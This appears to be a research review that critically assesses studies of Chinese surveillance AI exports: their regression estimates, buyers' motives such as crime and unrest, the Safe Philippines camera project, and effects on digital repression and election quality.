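The estimate for China's exports has a standard error of 10.3 points, so its 95 per cent range runs from about 2 to 42 points. This is fairly good evidence that a bias exists, but poor evidence of its size. For American exports, the same equation gives −1.5 points, with a standard error of 7.7 and a range from about −17 to 14. The two ranges overlap, so these separate results don't prove that the countries differ. Beraja and colleagues therefore also put both countries' exports into one equation. China's bias exceeded America's by 32.4 points,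 with a standard error of 10.3, which is much stronger evidence of a difference.

No other exporter in the dataset had a larger bias towards less democratic countries than China, and surveillance AI was the only one of China's advanced exports to show that bias. Chinese aid does not explain the pattern, because controlling for it lowers the estimate only from 22.2 to 21.8 points.

On average, American companies sold much less surveillance AI to autocracies than to democracies. America's null result means that no difference between the two groups remained after controlling for the buyers' wealth and the reach of other American technology.

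The same caution applies to another finding in the paper, that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely to import surveillance AI" from anywhere in the world. They make fewer than half as many surveillance AI deals as mature democracies. But they also buy less of other advanced technologies, and the gap in surveillance AI is smaller than those purchases would predict. The difference is 3.3 percentage points, averaged over all possible pairs of countries, most of which trade no surveillance AI. This suggests that demand in less democratic countries leans towards surveillance, whoever the seller is.

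Wealth is harder to rule out as a cause of China's bias. The equation controls for the total size of the buyer's economy, but not for population or income per head. A large poor country and a small rich one can have the same total income but very different budgets per police officer. Beraja and colleagues also replaced regime type with 167 other national characteristics, one at a time. Countries with above-median income per head were 24.2 points less likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, relative to other Chinese technology, and countries with above-median populations were 21.5 points more likely.

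Regime type is among the strongest predictors of which countries buy from China, but income per head and population are about as strong. Less democratic countries also tend to be poorer, so some of the 22 points may reflect poverty. A regression on regime type, population and income per head together would show how much, but the paper does not include one.

### Huawei's customers and the Indonesia effect

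Carter and Carter tested which country characteristics explain the value of Huawei's commitments to each country in each year from 2000 to 2017. Populous countries, poor countries and countries that received more Chinese aid got more from Huawei. A country's score on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy made no difference, and neither did its natural resources. Autocracies appeared to receive more when Carter and Carter looked at regime type alone, but this correlation disappeared when they included the other characteristics.

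If autocracies receive more Huawei technology because they are poor, their police and telecoms ministries still have it, even though the correlation with autocracy disappears once controls are added. The controls help show whether Huawei or Beijing picks customers for their politics, and Carter and Carter's result is evidence against such a preference.

Controlling for aid could hide a preference if Beijing gave more aid to autocracies and that aid then brought in Huawei. This is probably not a large problem, because Carter and Carter cite research by the economist Axel Dreher and colleagues that found no systematic preference for autocracies in Chinese development finance. A more serious problem is that AidData tracks Chinese state finance, so its records inevitably overrepresent countries with close financial ties to Beijing. Europe and the Middle East barely appear, although Greitens found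 Chinese police platforms in France, Germany and Saudi Arabia. Carter and Carter therefore compare poorer democracies with poorer autocracies, whereas Beraja and colleagues also include rich democracies.

The products differ as well. Most of the Huawei money went into communications. Every government wants a working phone network, but fewer have a pressing use for facial recognition software. Carter and Carter draw the same distinction between Huawei's transfers and the Chinese facial recognition exports that Beraja's team studied.

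The answer also depends on whether one counts deals or dollars. By value, democracies received about 55 per cent of Huawei's transfers and autocracies about 45 per cent. Indonesia, which Carter and Carter class as a democracy, received $391 million, far more than any other country. Excluding Indonesia, autocracies received nearly 70 per cent of the total value.

These percentages don't quite fit Carter and Carter's total of $1.6 billion. If autocracies had 45 per cent of that total, removing Indonesia would raise their share to about 60 per cent. It would rise to 70 per cent only if the total were about $1.1 billion. With either total, removing Indonesia shifts the majority from democracies to autocracies, and so does removing a single contract, the $300 million credit to Indonesia's state telephone company.

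Counting deals avoids this problem, since that credit would be one project out of 153, but it gives the credit the same weight as a set of 20 cameras in Kampala. Carter and Carter's equation falls between these two methods. It uses the logarithm of each year's value, so an increase from $1 million to $10 million counts as much as one from $10 million to $100 million. This greatly reduces Indonesia's influence, which helps explain how autocracies could appear to be favoured in the simple correlation even though democracies had received more of the money.

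Indonesia, the largest customer, can count as a democracy under one rating and as less than free under another. Of the 20 countries that received most from Huawei, Freedom House rates only Costa Rica "Free", according to Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary of Carter and Carter's research. The other 19, including Indonesia, are "Partly Free" or "Not Free".

### Police platforms in free and unfree countries

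Greitens asked the simpler question of whether a country had adopted at least one Chinese police platform between 2008 and 2019. Her examples of adopters range from France and Germany, through Uganda and Pakistan, to Laos and Saudi Arabia. She reported that a country's level of democracy was "not particularly strongly correlated" with adoption. She did not include the statistics behind this judgment but offered them on request, as part of a book in progress.

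Greitens's count, like Feldstein's, doesn't measure how much of the technology a country has, and it can't show whether German or American suppliers had a different mix of customers. Her result fits well with the averages from Beraja and colleagues, which also show only a small absolute difference between China's sales to autocracies and to democracies. They find a bias toward autocracies when they compare China's surveillance sales with its other exports and with other countries' sales, and Greitens made neither comparison.

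CSIS researchers placed 71 per cent of Huawei's safe city agreements in countries that Freedom House rates Partly Free or Not Free, according to *China-Technology Exports*, a digest from the Indian think tank CCAS. This is weaker evidence against her than it first seems, because those two categories include more than half of the world's countries, so even a seller with no interest in politics would make more than half of its deals there. Middle-income countries also accounted for 71 per cent of the agreements.

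CSIS's *Huawei's Global Cloud Strategy* gives a finer breakdown for Huawei's other government business, in cloud computing and online government services. Of these deals, 34 per cent were in Not Free countries, 43 per cent in Partly Free countries and 23 per cent in Free ones. Because the Partly Free group is so large, 77 per cent of the deals were outside Free countries and 66 per cent were outside Not Free ones. Partly Free countries were also the largest group in Feldstein's list of countries that relied mainly on Chinese AI surveillance.

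That middle group matters for the racing argument because sales to weak democracies would fit the view that China is promoting its model, while sales to settled autocracies would fit entrenchment. Beraja and colleagues group both kinds of country together, so either kind could account for most of their 22 points. An equation with three groups of countries instead of two would be more informative.

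### Moving the line between regimes

The paper defines its dividing line inconsistently. In the main text, autocracies and weak democracies score "below 6" and mature democracies score 7 or more, which leaves countries that score exactly 6 in neither group. The notes under the tables and maps put every country below 7 in the less democratic group. Polity's usual three-way classification counts a score of 6 as democratic. Beraja and colleagues report no results for any other cut-off.

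Reclassifying a few countries could almost eliminate the difference in the average number of Chinese deals between less democratic countries and mature democracies. For example, if four countries just below the cutoff for mature democracies had each made five deals with China, moving them above it would lower the average from 2.2 to about 2.0 in less democratic countries and raise it from 1.6 to about 1.9 in mature democracies. Reclassification would be less likely to eliminate China's larger share of less democratic countries' purchases, because mature democracies make many more deals with other suppliers.

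The equation also has no dates, so a country keeps one label for all 14 years even if its regime changes. Carter and Carter label each transfer by the regime in power at the time, so they count Tunisia's purchases under the dictator Ben Ali as sales to an autocracy, although Tunisians overthrew him in 2011 and then held free elections.

### Totals that do not match

The figures here from Beraja and colleagues come from the April 2025 version of their paper. As of that November, it was a working paper that the American Economic Review had invited them to resubmit, according to the CV of Kao (2025), a co-author. In their September 2023 draft, Beraja and colleagues reported that 44 per cent of China's deals and 24 per cent of America's were with less democratic countries. In the 2025 version, they omit those percentages and describe China's deals as nearly equally split.

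The averages in the 2025 table don't match the totals in the text. Multiplying the averages by the number of countries gives about 191 Chinese deals, 60 per cent of them with less democratic countries, and about 157 American deals. The text reports 238 Chinese and 211 American deals for the same 100 economies. For all exporters together, the table implies about 1,316 deals and the text reports 1,488. These gaps are far too large to be due to rounding.

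If all 47 missing Chinese deals were with mature democracies, the average mature democracy would have made more deals with China than the average less democratic country. But China's share of deals would still be higher in less democratic countries, even if all the remaining missing deals were with those countries. Its share would be about 20 per cent there and 13 per cent in mature democracies, a gap of 7 points instead of 17.

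The regressions also seem to include more countries than the table. They have 2,394 observations, whereas 100 countries and 17 technologies would give only 1,700. A larger sample may explain why autocracies and weak democracies make up 63.3 per cent of countries in the text but 52 out of 100 in the table. The 22-point estimate and the averages are therefore best read as related evidence, but neither can be calculated from the other.

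### American silence and American refusals

Unannounced American sales to dictators could make the share of American exports going to democracies look larger than it is. They would not affect the estimate of China's bias, because that estimate uses only Chinese exports.

The averages imply about 115 American deals with mature democracies and 42 with less democratic countries. For American sales to have the same mix as China's, there would have to be about 172 deals with less democratic countries. For under-reporting to explain the whole difference, researchers would have had to miss three out of every four of those deals while finding every deal with a mature democracy. Some under-reporting is likely, but this much would be surprising, because American companies publicise some of their sales to less democratic countries.

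American companies' public refusals to sell to some customers could also explain the difference between China and the United States. Of the 23 American companies in the dataset, three have published restrictions. IBM ruled out sales to certain kinds of regime, Microsoft to police departments, and Google to all governments. Because Microsoft's restriction was the first, in 2018, Beraja and colleagues repeated their analysis using only deals up to 2017. If the restrictions had caused the difference, it should have been absent in those years.

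In the earlier period, American surveillance AI already leaned towards mature democracies by 23 points (standard error 10.4). China's leaned towards less democratic countries by 16.6 points (standard error 9.9), which is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. This weaker Chinese result is also closer to the findings of Carter and Carter, whose data end in the same year as this period.

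The Chinese half of this test may contain a mistake, however. Its figures match, to the third decimal place, those in another table that uses only deals from Feldstein's bibliography. Two different samples are unlikely to produce identical results, so one set was probably copied from the other. The American figures differ between the two tables, but both show exports leaning towards mature democracies.

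American exports leaned away from autocracies before the published restrictions, so those restrictions can't have caused the pattern, but quieter ones could have. Companies may have turned autocratic customers away without announcing a policy, or export rules may have discouraged companies from bidding. Those customers may also have wanted something that Chinese companies offered and American ones did not.

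## Why do governments buy it?

Governments buy Chinese surveillance technology largely for their own reasons, including crime, unrest and tight budgets. Chinese state loans and diplomacy make some of the purchases easier. In her count of police platforms, Greitens found signs of both domestic demand and Chinese promotion. Countries with high crime rates were more likely to adopt a Chinese platform, and so were countries of strategic importance to China. She did not publish the size of either effect, so we can't tell from her study which mattered more. But she pointed out that city or regional officials, who have little to do with foreign policy, often choose these systems.

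### Crime

According to Greitens, Huawei changes its sales material by region, discussing extremism with Middle Eastern buyers, crime with Latin American buyers, and data handling and environmental protection with European buyers. Officials in Kenya, Ecuador and Myanmar have usually said they bought the technology to control crime, both to protect the public and to attract investment. These statements are weak evidence of motive, because a government that wanted to monitor its opponents would also cite crime. The link between crime rates and adoption is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on what officials say.

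Kenya's officials gave local reasons, but Chinese diplomats had been promoting this kind of project across the continent. *China's Surveillance Ecosystem & The Global Spread Of Its Tools* (Jili, 2022) describes how Beijing uses the Forum on China-Africa Cooperation, a regular meeting with African governments, to agree on joint work in counterterrorism, safe cities and cybersecurity. Beijing also offers finance, technical help and training. Jili argues that African governments buy with their own ambitions in mind, while Chinese promotion influences which tools they adopt. If Jili is right, Kenya would probably have wanted a way to police Nairobi whatever Beijing did, but might have chosen a different system.

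African demand also comes mostly from autocracies. Carter and Carter found that Africa had received nearly half of Huawei's technology transfers worldwide, and that 81 per cent of Africa's share went to autocracies. In such countries it is hard to tell whether a government wants to control crime or its opponents, since the same command centre serves both purposes.

There is very little evidence on whether the systems reduce crime. Huawei and other companies advertise successes in Kenya and Ecuador, but in 2020 Greitens described rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese platforms outside China as "thin to nonexistent". There is much more research on ordinary security cameras. The College of Policing, a British professional body, summarised 34 studies from the United Kingdom, 24 from the United States and others from seven more countries. *Are the Risks of the Safe Philippines Project Worth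 the Potential Benefits?* (2021), published by the Stratbase ADR Institute, a Philippine think tank, reports that the College found cameras had reduced crime overall, with some evidence of increases.

Most of those studies come from rich countries, where police can usually act on what a camera shows. They also don't establish whether the expensive parts of a safe city system, facial recognition and a command centre, add anything to the cameras. A mayor who buys the system to fight crime is therefore making a reasonable guess that the cameras will help, but it is much less certain that the rest will.

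### Price, credit and home-grown alternatives

Richer countries are less likely to buy surveillance AI from China, relative to other Chinese technology, which suggests that cost matters. Price comparisons are scarce, however. Chinese and other contracts have similar median values, but Beraja and colleagues don't know what each contract included, so one supplier might have delivered twice as many cameras as another for the same $22 million.

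In *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Greitens (2025) described countries that simply want less violent crime. She said China is too often the partner that offers them quick, affordable and relevant help, while help from the United States and its allies is slower and often piecemeal. This is an expert's judgment rather than a measurement, but it identifies speed as a selling point, which a price comparison would miss.

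Credit can substantially lower the effective price. In 2021 China Eximbank, a state bank, agreed to lend the Philippines $275.9 million towards a police camera system costing $396.8 million. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $257.9 million preferential buyer's credit*, whose title transposes two digits of the sum, lists the terms as 2 per cent interest over 20 years, with no repayments of principal for the first seven. AidData puts the loan's "grant element" at 41 per cent, meaning that the easy terms were worth as much as a gift of about $114 million, or 29 per cent of the contract price. The standard method assumes a fairly high interest rate on the alternative loan, so the true saving was smaller if the Philippines could have borrowed cheaply elsewhere.

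A country without its own AI companies can only get these systems from abroad. Beraja and colleagues found that, among autocracies and weak democracies, China's advantage over other suppliers was greater where domestic investment in AI was lower, even after controlling for the size of the buyer's economy. Because they rescaled both variables, the coefficient is hard to translate into a number of extra deals. They also did not test which variable changed first. A weak domestic industry could lead a government to Chinese suppliers, but cheap Chinese imports could also discourage domestic investment.

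### Buying in years of unrest

Beraja and colleagues also ran the most detailed test of a political motive, asking whether countries buy surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world, and counted 18.4 million events in twelve categories, including protests, threats, assaults and mass violence.

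The test compares each country with itself in other years. The outcome is 1 if the country made any surveillance AI deal with a Chinese supplier that year, and 0 if it made none. Slightly simplified, the equation is:

deal in year *t* = β₀ + Σ βₕ × unrest in year *h* + country effect + year effect

*h* runs from two years before the deal to two years after it. The country effect removes permanent differences between countries, such as size or distance from China. The year effect removes changes that affected every country at once, such as the growth of China's AI industry. The table gives the change in the chance of a deal, in percentage points, when unrest is one standard deviation higher. All figures are relative to the year before the unrest, and standard errors are in brackets. The added controls are each country's time trend, total trade and the size of its economy.

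| When the deal took place | Autocracies and weak democracies | The same, with added controls | Mature democracies, with added controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before the unrest | −2.5 (2.1) | −2.0 (2.2) | 2.7 (4.2) |
| Same year | 7.3 (4.1) | 9.7 (4.8) | −7.1 (5.3) |
| One year after | −2.4 (1.3) | −1.6 (1.3) | 0.9 (2.6) |
| Two years after | 0.7 (1.3) | 2.4 (1.6) | −2.6 (3.5) |

When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy is one standard deviation higher, the country is 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy from China that year. That is a large increase, since the average country in this group made 2.2 Chinese deals in 14 years, so its chance of making one in an ordinary year was at most about 16 per cent. But one standard deviation is also a lot of unrest, because a few turbulent countries produce many of the events. A small, usually quiet country might never see an increase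 that large.

The estimates are of borderline statistical significance. By convention, a result is significant if it is at least about 1.96 standard errors from zero. The 7.3-point estimate is 1.8 standard errors away and the 9.7-point estimate is 2.0. The 95 per cent range for the larger estimate runs from almost nothing to 19 points. Results for smart city deals alone are smaller, at 4 to 6 points, and equally borderline. When the team measures the number of deals and controls for total trade, the result is firmer, at about 2.6 standard errors from zero. However, this version has to leave out more than a quarter of the observations.

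Without the added controls, purchases fall by 2.4 points in the year after unrest. Beraja and colleagues treat this fall as no change but the increase in the year of the unrest as a finding, though both are 1.8 standard errors from zero. If both changes are real, some of the increase consists of purchases that governments would have made later anyway.

#### What the missing earlier trend can prove

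Beraja and colleagues find no sign that purchases were already rising before the unrest, and they read this as evidence that unrest causes purchases. The finding does count against two other explanations, that governments foresaw trouble and stocked up, or that unrest and purchases were both rising slowly for some other reason. In either case, purchases should have been rising before the unrest.

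However, it is not strong evidence. The equation uses the year before the unrest as its baseline, so the only earlier estimate is for two years before. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out a change of several points before the unrest.

Even if the earlier trend were perfectly flat, something else that happened in the same year could have caused both the protests and the purchase. A disputed election, for example, might set off protests and also bring in a security minister who likes cameras. Annual data also don't show the order of events within a year, so in some cases the purchase may have come before the protests. Large systems also take time to buy. The Philippine government took almost two years to go from a feasibility study to a contract for its cameras. Unrest is therefore more likely to speed up a deal already under discussion than to start a new one.

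Another complication is that the measure of unrest includes some of what governments do to their opponents. One of the paper's sample headlines is about police in Laos arresting activists who were planning protests. A government that has decided on a crackdown may make more arrests and buy more cameras in the same year, which would appear in the equation as unrest leading to imports. The count also includes assaults and fights, so it may partly overlap with violent crime.

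#### Other buyers, sellers and goods

The comparison with mature democracies makes the result more convincing. Their purchases from China did not rise with unrest, and if anything fell. With the added controls, the gap between the two groups is about 17 points, with a standard error of roughly 7, so it is somewhat better established than the result for either group alone. The comparison also makes it less likely that press coverage explains the result. Data on both unrest and deals come largely from published reports, so a year of heavy coverage could raise both counts, but it should do so in democracies too.

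The comparison with American suppliers is much less informative. Beraja and colleagues report no significant link between unrest and purchases from the United States. The American estimates for the year of unrest are larger than the Chinese ones (0.11 to 0.24, compared with 0.07 to 0.10), but their standard errors are about three times as large. It is also unclear from the notes whether the two sets of figures use the same scale. American sales to these countries were too rare for a useful test, so the data can't show that governments facing unrest turn to China rather than America.

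Two more comparisons help to show whether Chinese supply or buyers' demand drives the exports. Chinese arms sales to autocracies and weak democracies followed a similar pattern to surveillance AI exports, but Chinese investment and construction in those countries did not change with unrest. This fits better with governments seeking means of control when they feel threatened than with Beijing sending troubled partners more of everything, which should have increased construction too. Whether the purchases then make those governments more repressive needs separate evidence.

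### Partnerships and aid

On the push side, Greitens and Edward Goldring found in a working paper that the strongest predictor of whether a country had received Chinese surveillance technology was whether it had a strategic partnership with China, and at what level. These partnerships are formal diplomatic agreements with several levels. Iran, for example, has had a "comprehensive strategic partnership" since 2016.

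Greitens's testimony does not include the figures behind this finding, so it is unclear how much better partnerships predicted sales than crime or income did. Both governments also have to agree to a partnership. Beijing may steer technology towards its partners, but a government that already wants Chinese loans, trade and police equipment has good reason to seek a partnership. Partnerships may therefore not be the strongest cause of sales, even if they are the strongest predictor. A better test would be whether purchases rise after a partnership is upgraded, and whether surveillance purchases rise more than purchases of other Chinese goods.

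Participation in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, is weaker evidence for the same idea. Jili cites Feldstein's finding that 36 of the 63 countries with Chinese AI surveillance had joined the programme. So many countries have joined that this majority would be unsurprising even if Beijing had nothing to do with the sales.

Research on Chinese aid seems contradictory. Carter and Carter found that countries receiving more aid from China also received more from Huawei. Beraja and colleagues found almost no relationship between aid and surveillance AI deals. Countries with one standard deviation more aid were only 0.4 points more likely to buy surveillance AI, relative to other advanced Chinese technologies.

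Most of the difference probably comes from how each team found its deals. A Huawei project was much more likely to enter the records that Carter and Carter used if a Chinese state body had paid for it, so their data were almost certain to show some link with aid. Beraja and colleagues counted deals regardless of who paid for them.

The two teams also measured different things. Carter and Carter measured the value of a country's transfers. A state loan can raise that value by turning a small network contract into a very large one, without changing whether the country is a customer. Beraja and colleagues measured only whether a country had bought any surveillance AI, and most governments can afford a single set of cameras without help.

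Their result is also too imprecise to rule out an effect of aid. The 95 per cent range around the 0.4-point estimate runs from about −9 to +10 points. Replacing total aid with a narrower measure of Chinese financing raised the estimate to 3.6 points, with a standard error of 2.1. That falls short of statistical significance, but it is what one would expect if loans mattered and other aid did not. Together, the two studies suggest that Chinese state money makes purchases larger, but they leave open whether it creates new customers.

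### The Safe Philippines project

The Safe Philippines project, the camera system that China Eximbank agreed to finance, had both strong local demand and heavy Chinese involvement. The demand began in Davao, the southern city where Rodrigo Duterte was mayor for many years. In 2012 the city hired IBM, an American company, to upgrade its police command centre with video analytics and location tracking. In 2009 Human Rights Watch had reported on death squads there and said that Duterte's words and actions indicated support for killing criminal suspects.

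Duterte ran for president in 2016 on his record against crime, which polls showed was one of voters' main concerns, and promised to apply Davao's methods nationwide. His supporters could cite Davao's high place in an online ranking of safe cities. But Stratbase ADR Institute found no baseline figures to show whether the command centre had improved anything, and no study that separated its effect from that of Duterte's other policies.

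The Philippine interior department submitted a feasibility study for a national surveillance system in December 2016, and the government approved it in January 2018. The plan was for 12,000 cameras in Metro Manila and Davao, with facial and number-plate recognition and a national command centre. It would cost 20.31 billion pesos, about $400 million, of which China Eximbank would lend 19.11 billion. The government expected crime to fall by 15 per cent and emergency response times to improve by about a quarter. These targets came from the Chinese contractor, whose briefing contained matching figures.

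China's government had a strong influence on who got the contract. In July 2018 its embassy sent Manila a shortlist of companies that the Chinese commerce ministry recommended. The rules limited bidding to the three companies on the list and required bidders to be owned by the Chinese government. The interior department disqualified two of them, including Huawei, and chose China International Telecommunication Construction Corporation (CITCC), an affiliate of the state-owned China Telecom. Huawei was still to supply the cameras. Applications opened on 7 November, and the two sides signed the contract on 19 November as part of a visit by China's president, Xi Jinping.

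So Manila wanted the camera network and modeled it on an American system. Beijing's influence was over the choice of supplier. Philippine law lets the president waive the usual procurement rules for foreign aid loans, which made it possible to limit the competition to Chinese companies. Someone who looked only at the contract would find a Chinese state company, a Chinese state loan and a presidential visit, and might easily conclude that the whole project was China's idea.

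Legislators objected almost at once. Some senators worried about espionage, given Huawei's reputation and a 2017 Chinese law that obliges companies to help with intelligence work. The interior secretary, Eduardo Año, replied that China would provide only equipment and that Filipinos would run the system. Congress put a clause in the 2019 budget barring public money for surveillance systems from suppliers that posed a serious security risk. Duterte vetoed the clause in May 2019, and officials launched a pilot in the city of Marikina that November.

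The loan took much longer to arrange than the contract. The government applied for it in July 2019, but its own planning agency first wanted radio frequencies approved and agreements signed with the cities involved. By the time of the loan agreement in June 2021, the plan included only 16 of the 18 local governments, and one of the two missing was Davao, which had inspired the project. According to AidData, the loan covered about 70 per cent of the contract price, down from the 94 per cent originally planned.

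In May 2022 an interior undersecretary, Epimaco Densing, announced that his department had dropped the project. The loan agreement had come too late for the department to carry out the work under Duterte, according to Tupas (2022), in *DILG scraps P20 billion Safe Philippine project*. *Financial Performance of Ongoing NG Project Loans* (2023), published by the Philippine planning department, DEPDev, lists the loan as effective from August 2021 and cancelled on 21 July 2022. The Philippines never drew any of the money, according to a footnote in DEPDev's *CY 2022 ODA Portfolio Review* (2023).

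This outcome also matters for counts of Chinese exports. A researcher using press reports in 2019 would have found a signed contract worth almost $400 million and a launch ceremony, and could reasonably have listed the Philippines as a major customer. In early 2020, Greitens expected a fully working system by 2022.

It also makes a determined Chinese push look less likely, at least in this case. If Beijing had seen the network as a way to gain lasting influence over Philippine policing, it would have had good reason to release the money before Duterte's term ended. Manila caused some of the delay, but other Chinese projects in the country were also slow. A 2022 Philippine planning document listed only two donated bridges and one dam as complete among China's flagship infrastructure projects, according to Radio Free Asia's *Duterte aide*. The Chinese embassy claimed 17 completed projects.

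The department still wanted the cameras despite the Senate's objections. Densing recommended that the incoming government of Ferdinand Marcos Jr. revive the project and said the department would then look for new bidders, according to Inquirer News' *DILG exec urges next admin to pursue CCTV project for PH* (2022).

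## Does imported technology make governments more repressive?

Imported technology probably makes autocracies moderately more repressive. Carter and Carter found that after buying from Huawei, autocracies blocked more websites, shut down the internet more often, watched social media more closely and became more likely to arrest people for political posts. They found no consistent effect in democracies. Their results don't show whether another company's equipment would have had the same effect, or whether the autocracies that bought from Huawei lasted longer.

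### Estimating what buyers would have done anyway

Huawei's customers are poorer and more populous than other countries and receive more Chinese aid, so a direct comparison with non-customers would be misleading. They also bought in different years, and networks take years to build. Carter and Carter therefore use generalized synthetic control, a method that the political scientist Yiqing Xu published in 2017. It estimates how repressive each buyer would have been without the purchase, in three steps:

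1. Take only the countries that never received a Huawei transfer, and find the patterns over time that their repression scores share. One pattern might be a steady rise as smartphones spread, and another a jump after the Arab uprisings of 2011.
2. For each buyer, find the mix of these patterns that best reproduces its scores in the years before its first transfer.
3. Use that mix to predict the buyer's scores after the transfer, and subtract the predictions from the actual scores. The average difference, across buyers and years, is the estimated effect.

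Suppose a country's censorship score followed a mix of the shared patterns closely until it bought Huawei equipment in 2010. If the same mix predicts a score of 0.6 for 2015 and the actual score is 1.0, the estimated effect for that year is 0.4. The equation, slightly simplified, is:

score = effect × treated + controls + (country's weights × shared patterns) + error

The variable "Treated" equals 1 from the year a country first receives a transfer above a chosen size. The controls include protests, coups, presidential elections, national income and access to electricity. Carter and Carter used a variant of the method, called matrix completion, which also uses the buyers' own earlier years to find shared patterns. They required at least five years of data before each purchase and analysed autocracies and democracies separately.

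Unlike simpler methods, this one doesn't assume that buyers and non-buyers would have followed parallel paths if nobody had bought anything. But it can't remove the influence of other events that happened only in the buying country at the time of the purchase, such as a president's decision to start arresting bloggers.

As a check, Carter and Carter withheld the data for some of the years before each purchase and used the method to predict repression in those years. The predictions were accurate, so repression was probably not already rising faster in the buying countries.

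### The size of the effects

The scores come from V-Dem's country experts, who rate how often a government blocks political websites, how often it shuts down the internet, how thoroughly it monitors political content on social media, and how likely it is to arrest someone for a political post. None of the four ratings covers street cameras or facial recognition.

The table gives the estimated effects of transfers worth at least $1 million, with standard errors in brackets. Higher scores mean more repression. The last column is the autocracies' figure minus the democracies', treating the two samples as independent.

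| Outcome | Autocracies | Democracies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking websites | 0.399 (0.093) | 0.077 (0.052) | 0.32 (0.11) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.433 (0.102) | −0.125 (0.135) | 0.56 (0.17) |
| Monitoring social media | 0.395 (0.165) | 0.203 (0.135) | 0.19 (0.21) |
| Arrests for political posts | 0.207 (0.077) | −0.180 (0.176) | 0.39 (0.19) |

The average autocracy scores 0.94 on blocking and the average democracy −1.28, a gap of 2.22 points. The effect of 0.399 is about 18 per cent of that gap, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 10 to 26 per cent. Carter and Carter estimate that the effects on blocking, shutdowns and monitoring are 20 to 25 per cent of the gap between autocracies and democracies, and that the effect on arrests is about 10 per cent.

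The effects took a year or two to appear and then mostly held steady or grew slightly. Ten years after a transfer, shutdowns had increased by about 35 per cent of the gap, blocking by nearly 25, monitoring by nearly 20 and arrests by about 11. These figures depend on the earliest buyers, because only they had ten years of data after a transfer.

The estimated effect on blocking rises from 0.279 for transfers of at least $250,000 to 0.481 for those of at least $10 million, as one would expect if the equipment itself mattered. The effect on arrests doesn't follow this pattern and is indistinguishable from zero at the $10 million level. But only 19 countries, including democracies, received a transfer that large.

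The finding of no effect in democracies is less certain than it sounds. For transfers of at least $250,000, blocking in democracies rose by 0.140 (standard error 0.059), which is statistically significant. The estimates for social media monitoring in democracies are about 0.2 at every transfer size, roughly half the figure for autocracies. Carter and Carter say all the effects in democracies equal just 3 per cent of the gap between regimes. That is about right for blocking at the $1 million level, but it can't be right for monitoring, because if the effect of 0.395 in autocracies is at least 20 per cent of the gap, the effect of 0.203 in democracies must be at least 10 per cent.

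Autocracies and democracies clearly differ on shutdowns and blocking, by about three standard errors. The difference on arrests is borderline. On social media monitoring, the outcome closest to surveillance, the two groups are statistically indistinguishable.

The general pattern held when Carter and Carter changed the cutoff between autocracy and democracy, used two other statistical methods, or used Freedom House's internet freedom ratings in place of V-Dem's. In democracies, the Freedom House ratings improved after Huawei transfers because more people could get online and more content was available. In an earlier version of the paper limited to Africa, Carter and Carter found that the transfers might have slightly reduced human rights abuses in democracies, though this result was less consistent.

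### Is the effect specific to Huawei?

Carter and Carter argue that these effects are unique to Huawei, and they support this with two tests. In the first, they found that internet use, broadband subscriptions and landline telephones had no effect on digital repression. This is good evidence that getting more people online does not by itself make a government more repressive.

The study also tested Chinese development aid, weapons and official finance, and again found no effect. This was a check for bias among V-Dem's experts, who might assume that a country with many Chinese projects censors its internet. The results make such a general bias unlikely. A bias specific to Huawei is harder to rule out, because experts who have read about Huawei and spying may give a country a higher monitoring score, while news of a Chinese dam would not lead them to do so. Bias is a less likely explanation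 for the result on internet shutdowns, the outcome with the largest estimated effect, because experts are unlikely to miss a shutdown or report one that didn't happen.

Neither test shows whether the effect was unique to Huawei, because neither compares its customers with countries that bought similar networks from Ericsson, Nokia or ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company. Some countries in the comparison group surely bought from those companies, but the study doesn't separate them from countries that built very little.

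Ethiopia shows why it is difficult to isolate the effect of one supplier's technology. It is one of Huawei's largest autocratic customers, but ZTE built most of its national network. According to Feldstein's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2020), Israeli, Italian and German firms sold it spyware. Tekleberhan Woldearegay, a former head of the agency responsible for most of Ethiopia's digital repression, told Feldstein that it had also bought from America and had looked for the best technology everywhere. If a government buys from five countries within a few years, a study that records only the Huawei contracts will attribute the combined effect to Huawei.

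Huawei might really be different from its competitors. Its equipment can be as much as 30 per cent cheaper, so a government can afford more of it, and the company sometimes provides staff to help run it. Carter and Carter had to use the value of each contract as a rough guide to what was in it, so they couldn't distinguish a police command centre from a training course for students. Their evidence supports the claim that Huawei's contracts increased digital repression in autocracies, but not the stronger claim that a rival's contracts would have been harmless.

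### Elections in countries that bought during unrest

Beraja and colleagues studied elections rather than digital repression. Their dataset, NELDA, records whether the opposition could run without harassment, whether the media were biased, whether there was violence and whether monitors attended. They calculated how much each country's election quality changed between 2005–2007 and about 2020. They then tested whether the change was worse in countries that had bought more surveillance AI in years of high unrest, when autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to buy from China.

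The table shows the change in election quality that accompanies one standard deviation more of these purchases. Each row keeps the controls from the rows above it.

| Controls | Chinese sales to autocracies and weak democracies | American sales to autocracies and weak democracies | Chinese sales to mature democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.556 (0.209) | −0.671 (0.360) | 0.091 (0.026) |
| Total surveillance AI imports | −0.688 (0.224) | −0.675 (0.519) | −0.094 (0.097) |
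| Total unrest | −0.687 (0.217) | −0.676 (0.580) | −0.157 (0.240) |
| Total trade | −0.704 (0.210) | −0.680 (0.576) | 0.060 (0.196) |
| Size of the economy | −0.526 (0.209) | −0.540 (0.335) | 0.289 (0.255) |

The first two columns cover 46 countries and the third covers 45. Among autocracies and weak democracies, Chinese purchases accompany declines of 0.53 to 0.70 in the index. These declines are large, since the index's standard deviation within this group is only about 0.6. All five estimates are statistically significant.

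The estimates for American sales are nearly the same, from −0.54 to −0.68, but none is statistically significant. These countries bought so little from American companies that the estimates probably depend on a few buyers. The results give no reason to think that Chinese purchases accompany a worse decline than American ones, but the American estimates are too imprecise to establish that the declines are equal.

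Beraja and colleagues suggest that the purchases and the decline in elections may be "joint outcomes" of a regime's move towards greater political control; they don't claim that the cameras damaged the elections. If they are joint outcomes, elections would deteriorate even if the equipment never worked. The similar American estimates fit this reading well.

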